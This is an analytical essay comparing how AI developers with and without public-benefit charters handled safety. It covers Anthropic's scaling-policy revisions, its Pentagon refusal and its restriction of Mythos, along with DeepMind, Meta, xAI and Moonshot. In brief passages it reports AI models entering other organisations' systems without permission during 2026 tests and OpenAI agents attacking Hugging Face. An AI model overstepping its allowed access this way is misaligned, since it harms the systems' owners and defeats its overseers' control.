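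The best account of the Responsible Scaling Policy's effect comes from Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led its 2026 revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. He says the work depended on many teams with other priorities, and that they cooperated because the goal was public and the company's leaders backed it.

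This is an insider's judgement, but Karnofsky criticises the policy elsewhere and is unsure whether this effort was worth so much attention, so it is fairly good evidence that a written commitment changed behaviour at some cost. The commitment was a specific target with an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of meeting it. A charter clause about "the long term benefit of humanity" gives engineers much less guidance. Anthropic also described the costs as reasonable, so this rule had not yet forced it to choose between safety and its position in the market.

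### What the 2026 revision changed

Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations for the industry.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind a model | Pause training or delay release | Publish an assessment of the risk and the reasons for continuing |
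| If rivals are less careful | Keep the safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to follow the stricter recommendations alone |
| Money for a pause | A promise to plan for it | No equivalent promise |
| Changes to the policy | Board approves after consulting the trust | Board approves after consulting the trust |

Anthropic has still committed to delaying if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot match their level of safety. But a model counts as "highly capable" only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead.

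When it announced the revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that the old policy had relied on governments and other companies joining in once models became visibly dangerous. Governments had moved slowly, and the danger was hard to demonstrate. Anthropic's models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to provide some future safeguards alone, citing a report in which the research institute RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

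Anthropic argued mainly that the world could become less safe if it paused alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop for years, so they felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think their decisions were unreasonable.

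Under the rules then in force, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose the revision, and the board had to approve it in consultation with the trust. The trustees could advise against it but not block it, and the directors they had chosen were not yet a majority of the board. The trust exists to protect the mission, but whether the trustees agreed with Anthropic's reasoning or objected and were overruled is unknown because their advice is not public.

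The trustees did gain some power. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report that makes the case for going ahead. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that version 3.2, in April, also let the trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. These powers are the closest the trustees come to a vote on a release. However, the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so it could take these powers away.

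### Is a lone pause pointless?

In the earlier invented example, a delay cost a developer $3bn. To a company that gave outsiders' losses full weight, the delay was worth $11bn if every developer waited and $2.2bn if only one did. Let *q* be the chance that a lone pause brings the others along, whether by example or by alarming governments into action. Pausing alone is worthwhile when

q × A + (1 − q) × B > C

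where A is the value of a pause that everyone joins, B the value of a pause that nobody joins and C the cost. With these numbers, *q* must exceed about 9%. If Anthropic is right that careless rivals would take the lead, a pause that nobody joins might instead raise the risk by 0.2 percentage points. B would then be minus $2.2bn, and *q* would have to exceed about 39%. A company that cares only about its shareholders values even a general pause at $1bn, so it never pauses at this price.

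Two people who care equally about the public can therefore disagree about whether a company should pause alone because they disagree about *q*. Karnofsky thinks *q* is low because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and outsiders would mostly think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but think a pause would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious and might have prompted others to act. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks, but the press soon described one at Anthropic too. This suggests that *q* is above zero, although pressure from employees may have affected both companies.

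Anthropic probably had enough money for a short pause. Mowshowitz reports that its cash flow was $3.9bn in surplus in the first half of 2026. The greater danger was falling behind, which a company with no mission would fear just as much. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the head of Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, had also suggested that no developer could slow down without regulation. A shareholder-value firm would therefore have dropped the promise, but so would a public-spirited firm with a low estimate of *q*.

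### The argument about broken promises

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another thought people had made career decisions because of that promise. A third pointed out that Amodei and, through his marriage, Karnofsky stood to become billionaires when Anthropic went public.

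Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but writes that the policy always allowed for revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fairly describes the 2024 footnote but poorly describes the 2023 text, whose only exception was for an emergency. The critics have the stronger case about what the company originally promised.

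It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have kept the promise. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that would fail when somebody relied on it. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they value the new risk reports, which cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells.

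Some critics still think Anthropic could have promised more. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They argue that neither promise would have put it far behind a rival, so the risk of falling behind by pausing alone does not explain why Anthropic left them out. If the industry has a collective problem, they add, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic already helps prepare for legislation by publishing its risks and inviting outside reviewers.

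### Lapses, and the pace of releases

Anthropic had failed to follow its safety policy fully before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also not designed the tests in one area with the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, which seems plausible for the three-day delay. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing tests made them worse.

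Two changes to Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 mattered more. In March Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* asks what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process involving the board and the trust. In May, when it first applied the level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that people trying to make weapons were more likely to trick a public version into helping them. Both explanations are reasonable, but each change also made it easier to release the next model.

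By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to show that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the work of a junior AI researcher. It decided that the model had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had written the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, and published a version of it.

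The biology trial illustrates the pressure better. Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic was partly responsible for this, because it could have waited for the results before releasing its next model. It presumably did not want to give its competitors that time. Anthropic's models were also among those that got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests in 2026, which was a much more serious lapse than a late evaluation.

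### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted military customers, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term.

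After Anthropic refused, Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that President Trump also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic.

According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic defended its position by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance of the population violated fundamental rights. Both reasons fit a charter about the long-term benefit of humanity. But a director who thought a stronger American military was good for humanity could have signed Hegseth's contract under the same clause.

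Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Unlike Anthropic's managers, an elected government answers to voters for how it uses force. A commander also has good reason to worry about software whose maker might object to a mission halfway through. These are reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but they less obviously justify labelling Anthropic a security risk, which was the question the courts had to decide.

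Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws:

- **Late March:** A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily stopped the administration from enforcing its wider ban.
- **8 April:** The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges nonetheless thought the company would probably suffer "some irreparable harm".
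- **27 August:** Lin struck down the designation before her as unconstitutional retaliation. She pointed out that the Pentagon had gone on seeking work with Anthropic, which did not suggest "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).
- **25 September:** The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.
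- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

The appeal ruling still stood in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Until the court acts, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon. Military contractors can use Claude only outside their work for the department.

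### What the refusal cost, and who chose it

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200m, about 0.4% of its annualised revenue, which SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* puts at $47bn by the time the company first filed to list, in June. The designation cost the company much more. Anthropic told the courts that it had lost billions of dollars of business, although a company suing over its losses has an incentive to overestimate them.

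The dispute did not deter investors for long. SAN reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380bn in February to $965bn in May, and it listed in November at about $1.5tn. The refusal may have helped by convincing customers and staff that the company kept its word, or it may have hurt slightly while demand for better models raised the valuation. The figures are consistent with either explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to the business, so Anthropic did not present the dispute to investors as good publicity.

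A company run for profit might have given up a $200m contract to protect its reputation, since a rise of less than 0.5% in other sales would have replaced the revenue. But Hegseth had threatened the designation before Anthropic answered. If the company expected the designation to cost $3bn a year, other sales would have had to rise by more than 6% to compensate. Managers who cared only about profit could have avoided that risk by signing. It therefore seems likely that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said, and the refusal is the best evidence so far that they will accept a large loss on principle.

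The decision is much weaker evidence about the charter. Amodei took part in the negotiation, and no published account describes any role for the trust. Nolan's article also lists Amodei's reputation among the risk factors, which suggests that the business depends closely on him. PBC status probably made little legal difference, because directors of an ordinary company could have defended the same decision by saying that unreliable weapons would ruin its reputation.

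The trust was also designed to resist pressure from shareholders, but in this dispute the pressure came from the government, a customer that could punish Anthropic without owning shares. In most of the cases so far, law and regulators have pushed companies towards caution. Here the government made caution more expensive, and the appeals court accepted Anthropic's safety restrictions as a reason to exclude the company.

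### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, so a criminal with access could have used it to break into other people's systems. Anthropic limited it to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, under a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations were to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic offered up to $100m of free use and planned to charge for anything beyond that.

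No written rule seems to have required Anthropic's caution over Mythos. The policy it had adopted in February set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage and automated research, but Williams and Freund note that it dropped earlier references to cyber operations. Version 3.1, published on 2 April, only clarified that Anthropic could pause or take other precautions when the policy did not require them. The 2023 policy had allowed a similar step, offering a dangerous model to a small group of vetted users. Anthropic showed this caution just after critics had attacked it for weakening its rules.

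The lost sales are hard to estimate. If a general release had raised Anthropic's revenue of $47bn a year by a tenth, each month of waiting would have cost about $390m in sales. The loss of profit would have been smaller, because running the model for millions of customers takes a lot of computing power. If Anthropic had no spare chips, it could use the ones this model would have needed to serve customers of its other models.

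The decision also benefited Anthropic. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is a striking advertisement for it, and the programme put Anthropic's best product in front of some of the world's richest customers. The programme also gave the government a reason to want the company's help. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the administration was looking for a way to use Mythos against cyber threats while its lawyers defended the Pentagon's designation. Sceptics can reasonably see this as good marketing and as a head start for large companies over small ones. Supporters can answer that the partners maintain software almost everyone relies on, so repairs to it protect people who never had access to the model.

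Both accounts can be true, so the decision is a poor test of the charter. Suppose a five-month restriction cost about $2bn in sales, and a major attack using Mythos would have cost Anthropic $20bn in damages and lost customers. A company run purely for its owners would accept the restriction if it reduced the chance of such an attack by ten percentage points. OpenAI did much the same that September when it released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first.

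The trust's part in the decision is unknown, but its directors were not yet a majority of the board when Anthropic announced the restriction.

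## AI developers run for shareholders, and xAI's dropped mandate

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with companies whose directors have no mandate to weigh a public benefit against profit. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent. Meta, which owns Facebook, is also listed, but its founder controls it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, dropped its stakeholder mandate in 2024 and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. If a written mandate makes developers more careful, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should behave worse than OpenAI and Anthropic when safety costs money. Outside experts do give Meta and xAI much lower marks, but they rate Google DeepMind close to OpenAI, and companies both with and without a mandate have retreated from promises to pause development.

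### DeepMind's bid for independence

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up whose founders already thought that very powerful AI could be dangerous. DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's leaders had suggested several options, including a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the negotiations in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

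Alphabet had little reason to agree to a nonprofit structure, which would probably have limited its power to use the DeepMind research it had funded for seven years. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory, and the combined Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the company's main AI model.

The failed bid makes DeepMind a useful comparison with Anthropic. The leaders of both wanted a structure that would partly protect them from commercial pressure, but only Anthropic's founders were free to write one. DeepMind's later record therefore gives some idea of what safety-minded leaders do without a mandate.

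Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Google promises to test for these levels and to match them with safeguards against theft and misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Google has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

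In the 2024 version, Google planned to pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google has effectively voided this commitment. The institute also finds it unclear who inside Google could halt a release without its executives' agreement. OpenAI has a committee with that power, although the institute objects that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

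Google's critics have focused on its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened an early version to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Waiting three weeks would have put it at some disadvantage against its rivals, so the order of events suggests that it put speed first. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI's operating agreement still ranked the mission above profit at the time, but this made no visible difference to the decision.

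### Meta's open models and narrow framework

Meta's directors run the company to increase its own value, as they argued successfully in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, holds a majority of the votes, so other investors cannot force him to pursue more profit.

For several years Meta published its Llama models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot take the weights back. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were safer because more people could inspect them. He also said that openness did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business.

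A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it kept the weights private. Doing so is safer if a model is dangerous, but it is also more profitable for a company that wants to charge for the model, so Meta's change of policy is weak evidence of how much it considers the public's interests.

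Meta has also published a more detailed safety framework, which helped it rise from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index. Reviewers praised its analysis of how attacks might happen but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also objected that Meta does not disclose its danger thresholds or give its board any power over releases. In the first version, from early 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk it could not reduce. The reviewers found that Meta, too, has backed away from its commitment to pause.

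Meta's record of actual harm mostly involves children. One reviewer cites a $375m jury finding over children's safety and incidents in which Meta's chatbots acted as sexual companions. Meta earned about $200bn in revenue in 2025, or more than $375m a day, so a penalty of that size is unlikely to change its behaviour unless many more follow. Meta also lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. However, OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged people who later killed themselves, so OpenAI's public mission has not kept it from facing similar allegations of harm.

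### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. In April it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that the new status required xAI to publish an annual account of its public impact. In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and gave up the status.

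xAI did not announce that it had dropped its benefit corporation status. The legal advocacy group LASST reported the change in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI told the court that it was a Nevada benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, and it repeated the claim in May 2025, a year after the claim had stopped being true. Most likely, xAI's lawyers copied an old description and nobody at the company noticed. If so, the status cannot have played much part in how xAI made decisions.

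It is unclear why xAI dropped the mandate. The company raised $6bn from investors in the same month, and some of them may have preferred an ordinary company. But Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation, so investors do not usually insist on an ordinary company.

Comparing xAI's conduct before and after it gave up its benefit corporation status would be the best test of a stakeholder mandate. As a benefit corporation, it launched Grok on Musk's social network, X, and published no safety framework. In the month it gave up the status, it signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month. A voluntary promise with a deadline therefore led xAI to publish a draft framework, which it had not done during thirteen months under a legal duty to society. However, its models were also less capable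 in the earlier period and may have seemed to need less oversight.

In other respects, xAI's record after the change is poor. It ran gas turbines at its new data centre in Memphis before it had air pollution permits, arguing that temporary turbines did not need them. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. Within days xAI launched Grok 4, but it published no safety document for it until August. The institute's reviewers criticise xAI because users made Grok produce sexual images of real people, including children. They see no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and they describe "gaping holes" in its tests.

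It is unclear whether dropping the mandate changed xAI's conduct. The turbines are the strongest evidence that it did, because xAI's old charter mentioned the environment and the work in Memphis began within weeks of the change. But a benefit corporation's directors could also have decided that the speed was worth the pollution, and only xAI's shareholders could have challenged them. There are no grades from before the change to compare, because the institute published its first index in late 2024. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh came in 2026, two years after the change.

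Musk's own opinions don't explain the record well either. In March 2023, the month he registered xAI, he joined other signatories of a Future of Life Institute open letter in asking all developers to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. He was evidently worried about AI and willing to adopt a stakeholder mandate, at least for a year. He was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, which gave him a reason to take less care over safety.

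### What belonging to SpaceX means

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a share deal that valued xAI at about $250bn. SpaceX went public on 12 June in a record $75bn share sale, according to Scripps News' *Elon Musk on brink of becoming world’s first trillionaire* (2026). It is a Texas corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors owe the usual duties to the company and its shareholders, and have no public benefit to balance against those duties.

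Restoring xAI's old charter would now achieve very little. The directors of a wholly owned subsidiary normally run it for the parent's benefit, and SpaceX would be the only shareholder able to enforce the charter.

Other investors in SpaceX have little influence too. Musk holds 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). This lets him elect the whole board and exempts the company from some of the stock exchange's governance rules, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus. Only holders of a special class of shares, which he controls, can remove him as chief executive. Texas also lets a listed company require shareholders to own as much as 3% of it before they can sue on its behalf, whereas investors in a listed Delaware PBC need only $2m worth of shares to enforce the balancing duty. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*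 (2026), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that this loosening of constraints should worry even investors who think Musk is the best person to run the company.

Although xAI belongs to a company with a duty to shareholders, those shareholders could not force Musk to release an unsafe model or stop him from releasing one. Anthropic's founders similarly control most of their company's votes. The main structural differences are that Anthropic has a public benefit in its charter and a trust that chooses some of its directors, but the two companies are also run by very different people.

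SpaceX has financial reasons to hurry. Axios reports that the company lost $4.27bn in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.69bn. It also has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25bn a month, or $15bn a year, which is about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. So the shareholders of SpaceX, an ordinary company, now have a large interest in the growth of Anthropic, a PBC.

### Moonshot gives up part of a score

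Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has no known public benefit mandate, but in October 2026 it weakened the hacking skills of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

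That is a large sacrifice judged by the share of tasks the model failed, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but a modest one relative to its improvement over the previous model. That model had completed 33% of tasks, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement and still published a model much better at hacking. Criminals may also be able to restore some of the lost skill, because Moonshot released the weights in November and anyone can train the model further.

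The commercial cost was probably small. Some security companies use models to attack their own systems and will want the higher score, but most customers will not notice the difference. Sebastian Raschka, in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), reports that the model still led its open-weight rivals on a general index of ability.

Moonshot also had reason to reassure foreign governments. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the hacking skills of Moonshot's previous model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The US president's science adviser had also accused Moonshot of training on the output of an Anthropic model and of having access to export-controlled chips. A company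 run for its shareholders might well give up 9.5 points on one test to reduce the risk of a ban. Whatever the motive, Moonshot's decision shows that a developer can choose to weaken its own product without a mandate.

### How the companies rank

The AI Safety Index is the easiest way to compare companies across many decisions. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to each of nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit. The overall score is an average on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

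| Company | Legal form | Overall grade | Score | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | C+ | 2.66 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | PBC | C | 2.28 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | C | 2.01 | 2.0 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | D+ | 1.32 | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | D- | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an ordinary company | D- | 0.87 | 0.7 |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary company | F | 0.65 | 0.5 |
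| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | F | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | F | 0.33 | 0.1 |

The two PBCs rank first and second, which would have a one in 36 chance of happening if legal form were unrelated to the grades. But one of the indicators is a company's "structure and mandate", for which the experts could reward PBC status. The last column avoids this circularity by averaging the published letter grades for the five areas other than governance. The top three stay in the same order, but OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by only about a tenth of a grade point.

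The differences among the ordinary companies are much larger. Neither Google DeepMind nor Mistral has a public benefit mandate, yet Google DeepMind's overall score is 1.68 points above Mistral's and only 0.27 below OpenAI's. The institute notes that Mistral's leaders consistently play down extreme risks, while Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Leaders' beliefs and money for safety research are a more plausible explanation of the gap between Google DeepMind and Mistral than anything in a charter.

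Beliefs also make the PBCs' lead hard to interpret. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they wrote the charter. If worried founders tend both to choose PBC status and to spend more on safety, the PBCs would rank highest even if the status itself had no effect. DeepMind is the closest thing to a control, because its leaders wanted a special structure and were refused one. It ranks just below the two companies that have one, which suggests that the structure has a small effect, although an estimate based on one such company is very rough.

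Another problem is that the scores depend partly on how much a company discloses. The five companies that returned the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's score. In the analysis of whistleblowing policies, for example, a company scores zero on any item for which the institute has no information. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. PBCs that advertise their mission have a particular reason to publish a lot.

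A rating of behaviour would suffer less from this problem. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on one that found large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. But several of the ordinary companies in the index publish their weights, while the two PBCs keep their main models closed, so it would be hard to separate the effect of legal form from that of business model. The index also closed six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it missed the most important recent evidence about OpenAI.

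### Similar decisions, different charters

Comparing companies that faced much the same choice avoids some of these problems.

| Choice | Companies with a mandate | Companies without one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic and OpenAI weakened theirs | Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs |
| Limit a model that is good at hacking | Anthropic restricted access; OpenAI released in stages | Moonshot removed attack material from training |
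| Put limits on military customers | Anthropic refused unrestricted use; OpenAI seeks defence work | Google and Meta seek defence work; xAI promises no "ideological constraints" |

The companies have behaved most alike on their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that all four had weakened or dropped these promises by July 2026, before governments had created durable replacements. Some now make their caution depend on what competitors do, which the Future of Life Institute thinks encourages a race to the bottom. If the charters made a substantial difference, at least one PBC might have kept more of its promise than Google or Meta did, though even a public-spirited company might refuse to pause alone.

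Anthropic clearly stands apart from the other companies only in the row on military work. The same four developers had all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. PBC status is unlikely to explain the difference, since OpenAI has a stricter safety clause than Anthropic and did not take the same position. Anthropic has also faced criticism in this area, and the reviewers cite a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision.

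### What the law requires of every developer

Some safety measures are now compulsory for large developers of any legal form, so they can no longer be attributed to a developer's mandate. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

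| | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with revenue above $500m that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Write it, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Release | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments | Send the AI Office a report, and proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
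| Outside testers | Disclose how far they took part | Use them in most cases |
| Serious incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1m per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is more, under the AI Act |

SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. Developers must offer them an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI.

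The EU code is addressed to companies with very different attitudes to safety. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show in its own way how it does so.

These rules push companies run for shareholders towards the conduct that a mandate might otherwise have produced. Meta and xAI now have to publish frameworks, so a PBC stands out less for having one. The institute notes that five companies, three of them without a mandate, published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

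Fines alone would not always deter a developer from skipping safety work. In the earlier invented example, three months of extra safety work cost a developer $3bn. If it skipped that work when its framework required it, the fine under SB 53 would be at most $1m per violation. With revenue of $50bn, the EU could fine it up to $1.5bn, half of what it saved. The EU can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and the threat of losing those sales may deter it more than the fine.

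Both sets of rules leave the most important judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but sets no limit on risk. A signatory of the EU code may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but it largely decides for itself what is acceptable. The institute's reviewers complain that companies rarely express their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has crossed one. Directors who give the public more weight could choose a stricter threshold, and this is the main way the law leaves for a charter to affect safety decisions.

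National security officials have further limited directors' discretion over the most powerful models. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order the company to suspend it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and opened it to the public on 9 July. Both companies were PBCs, but their directors did not decide alone who could use the models.
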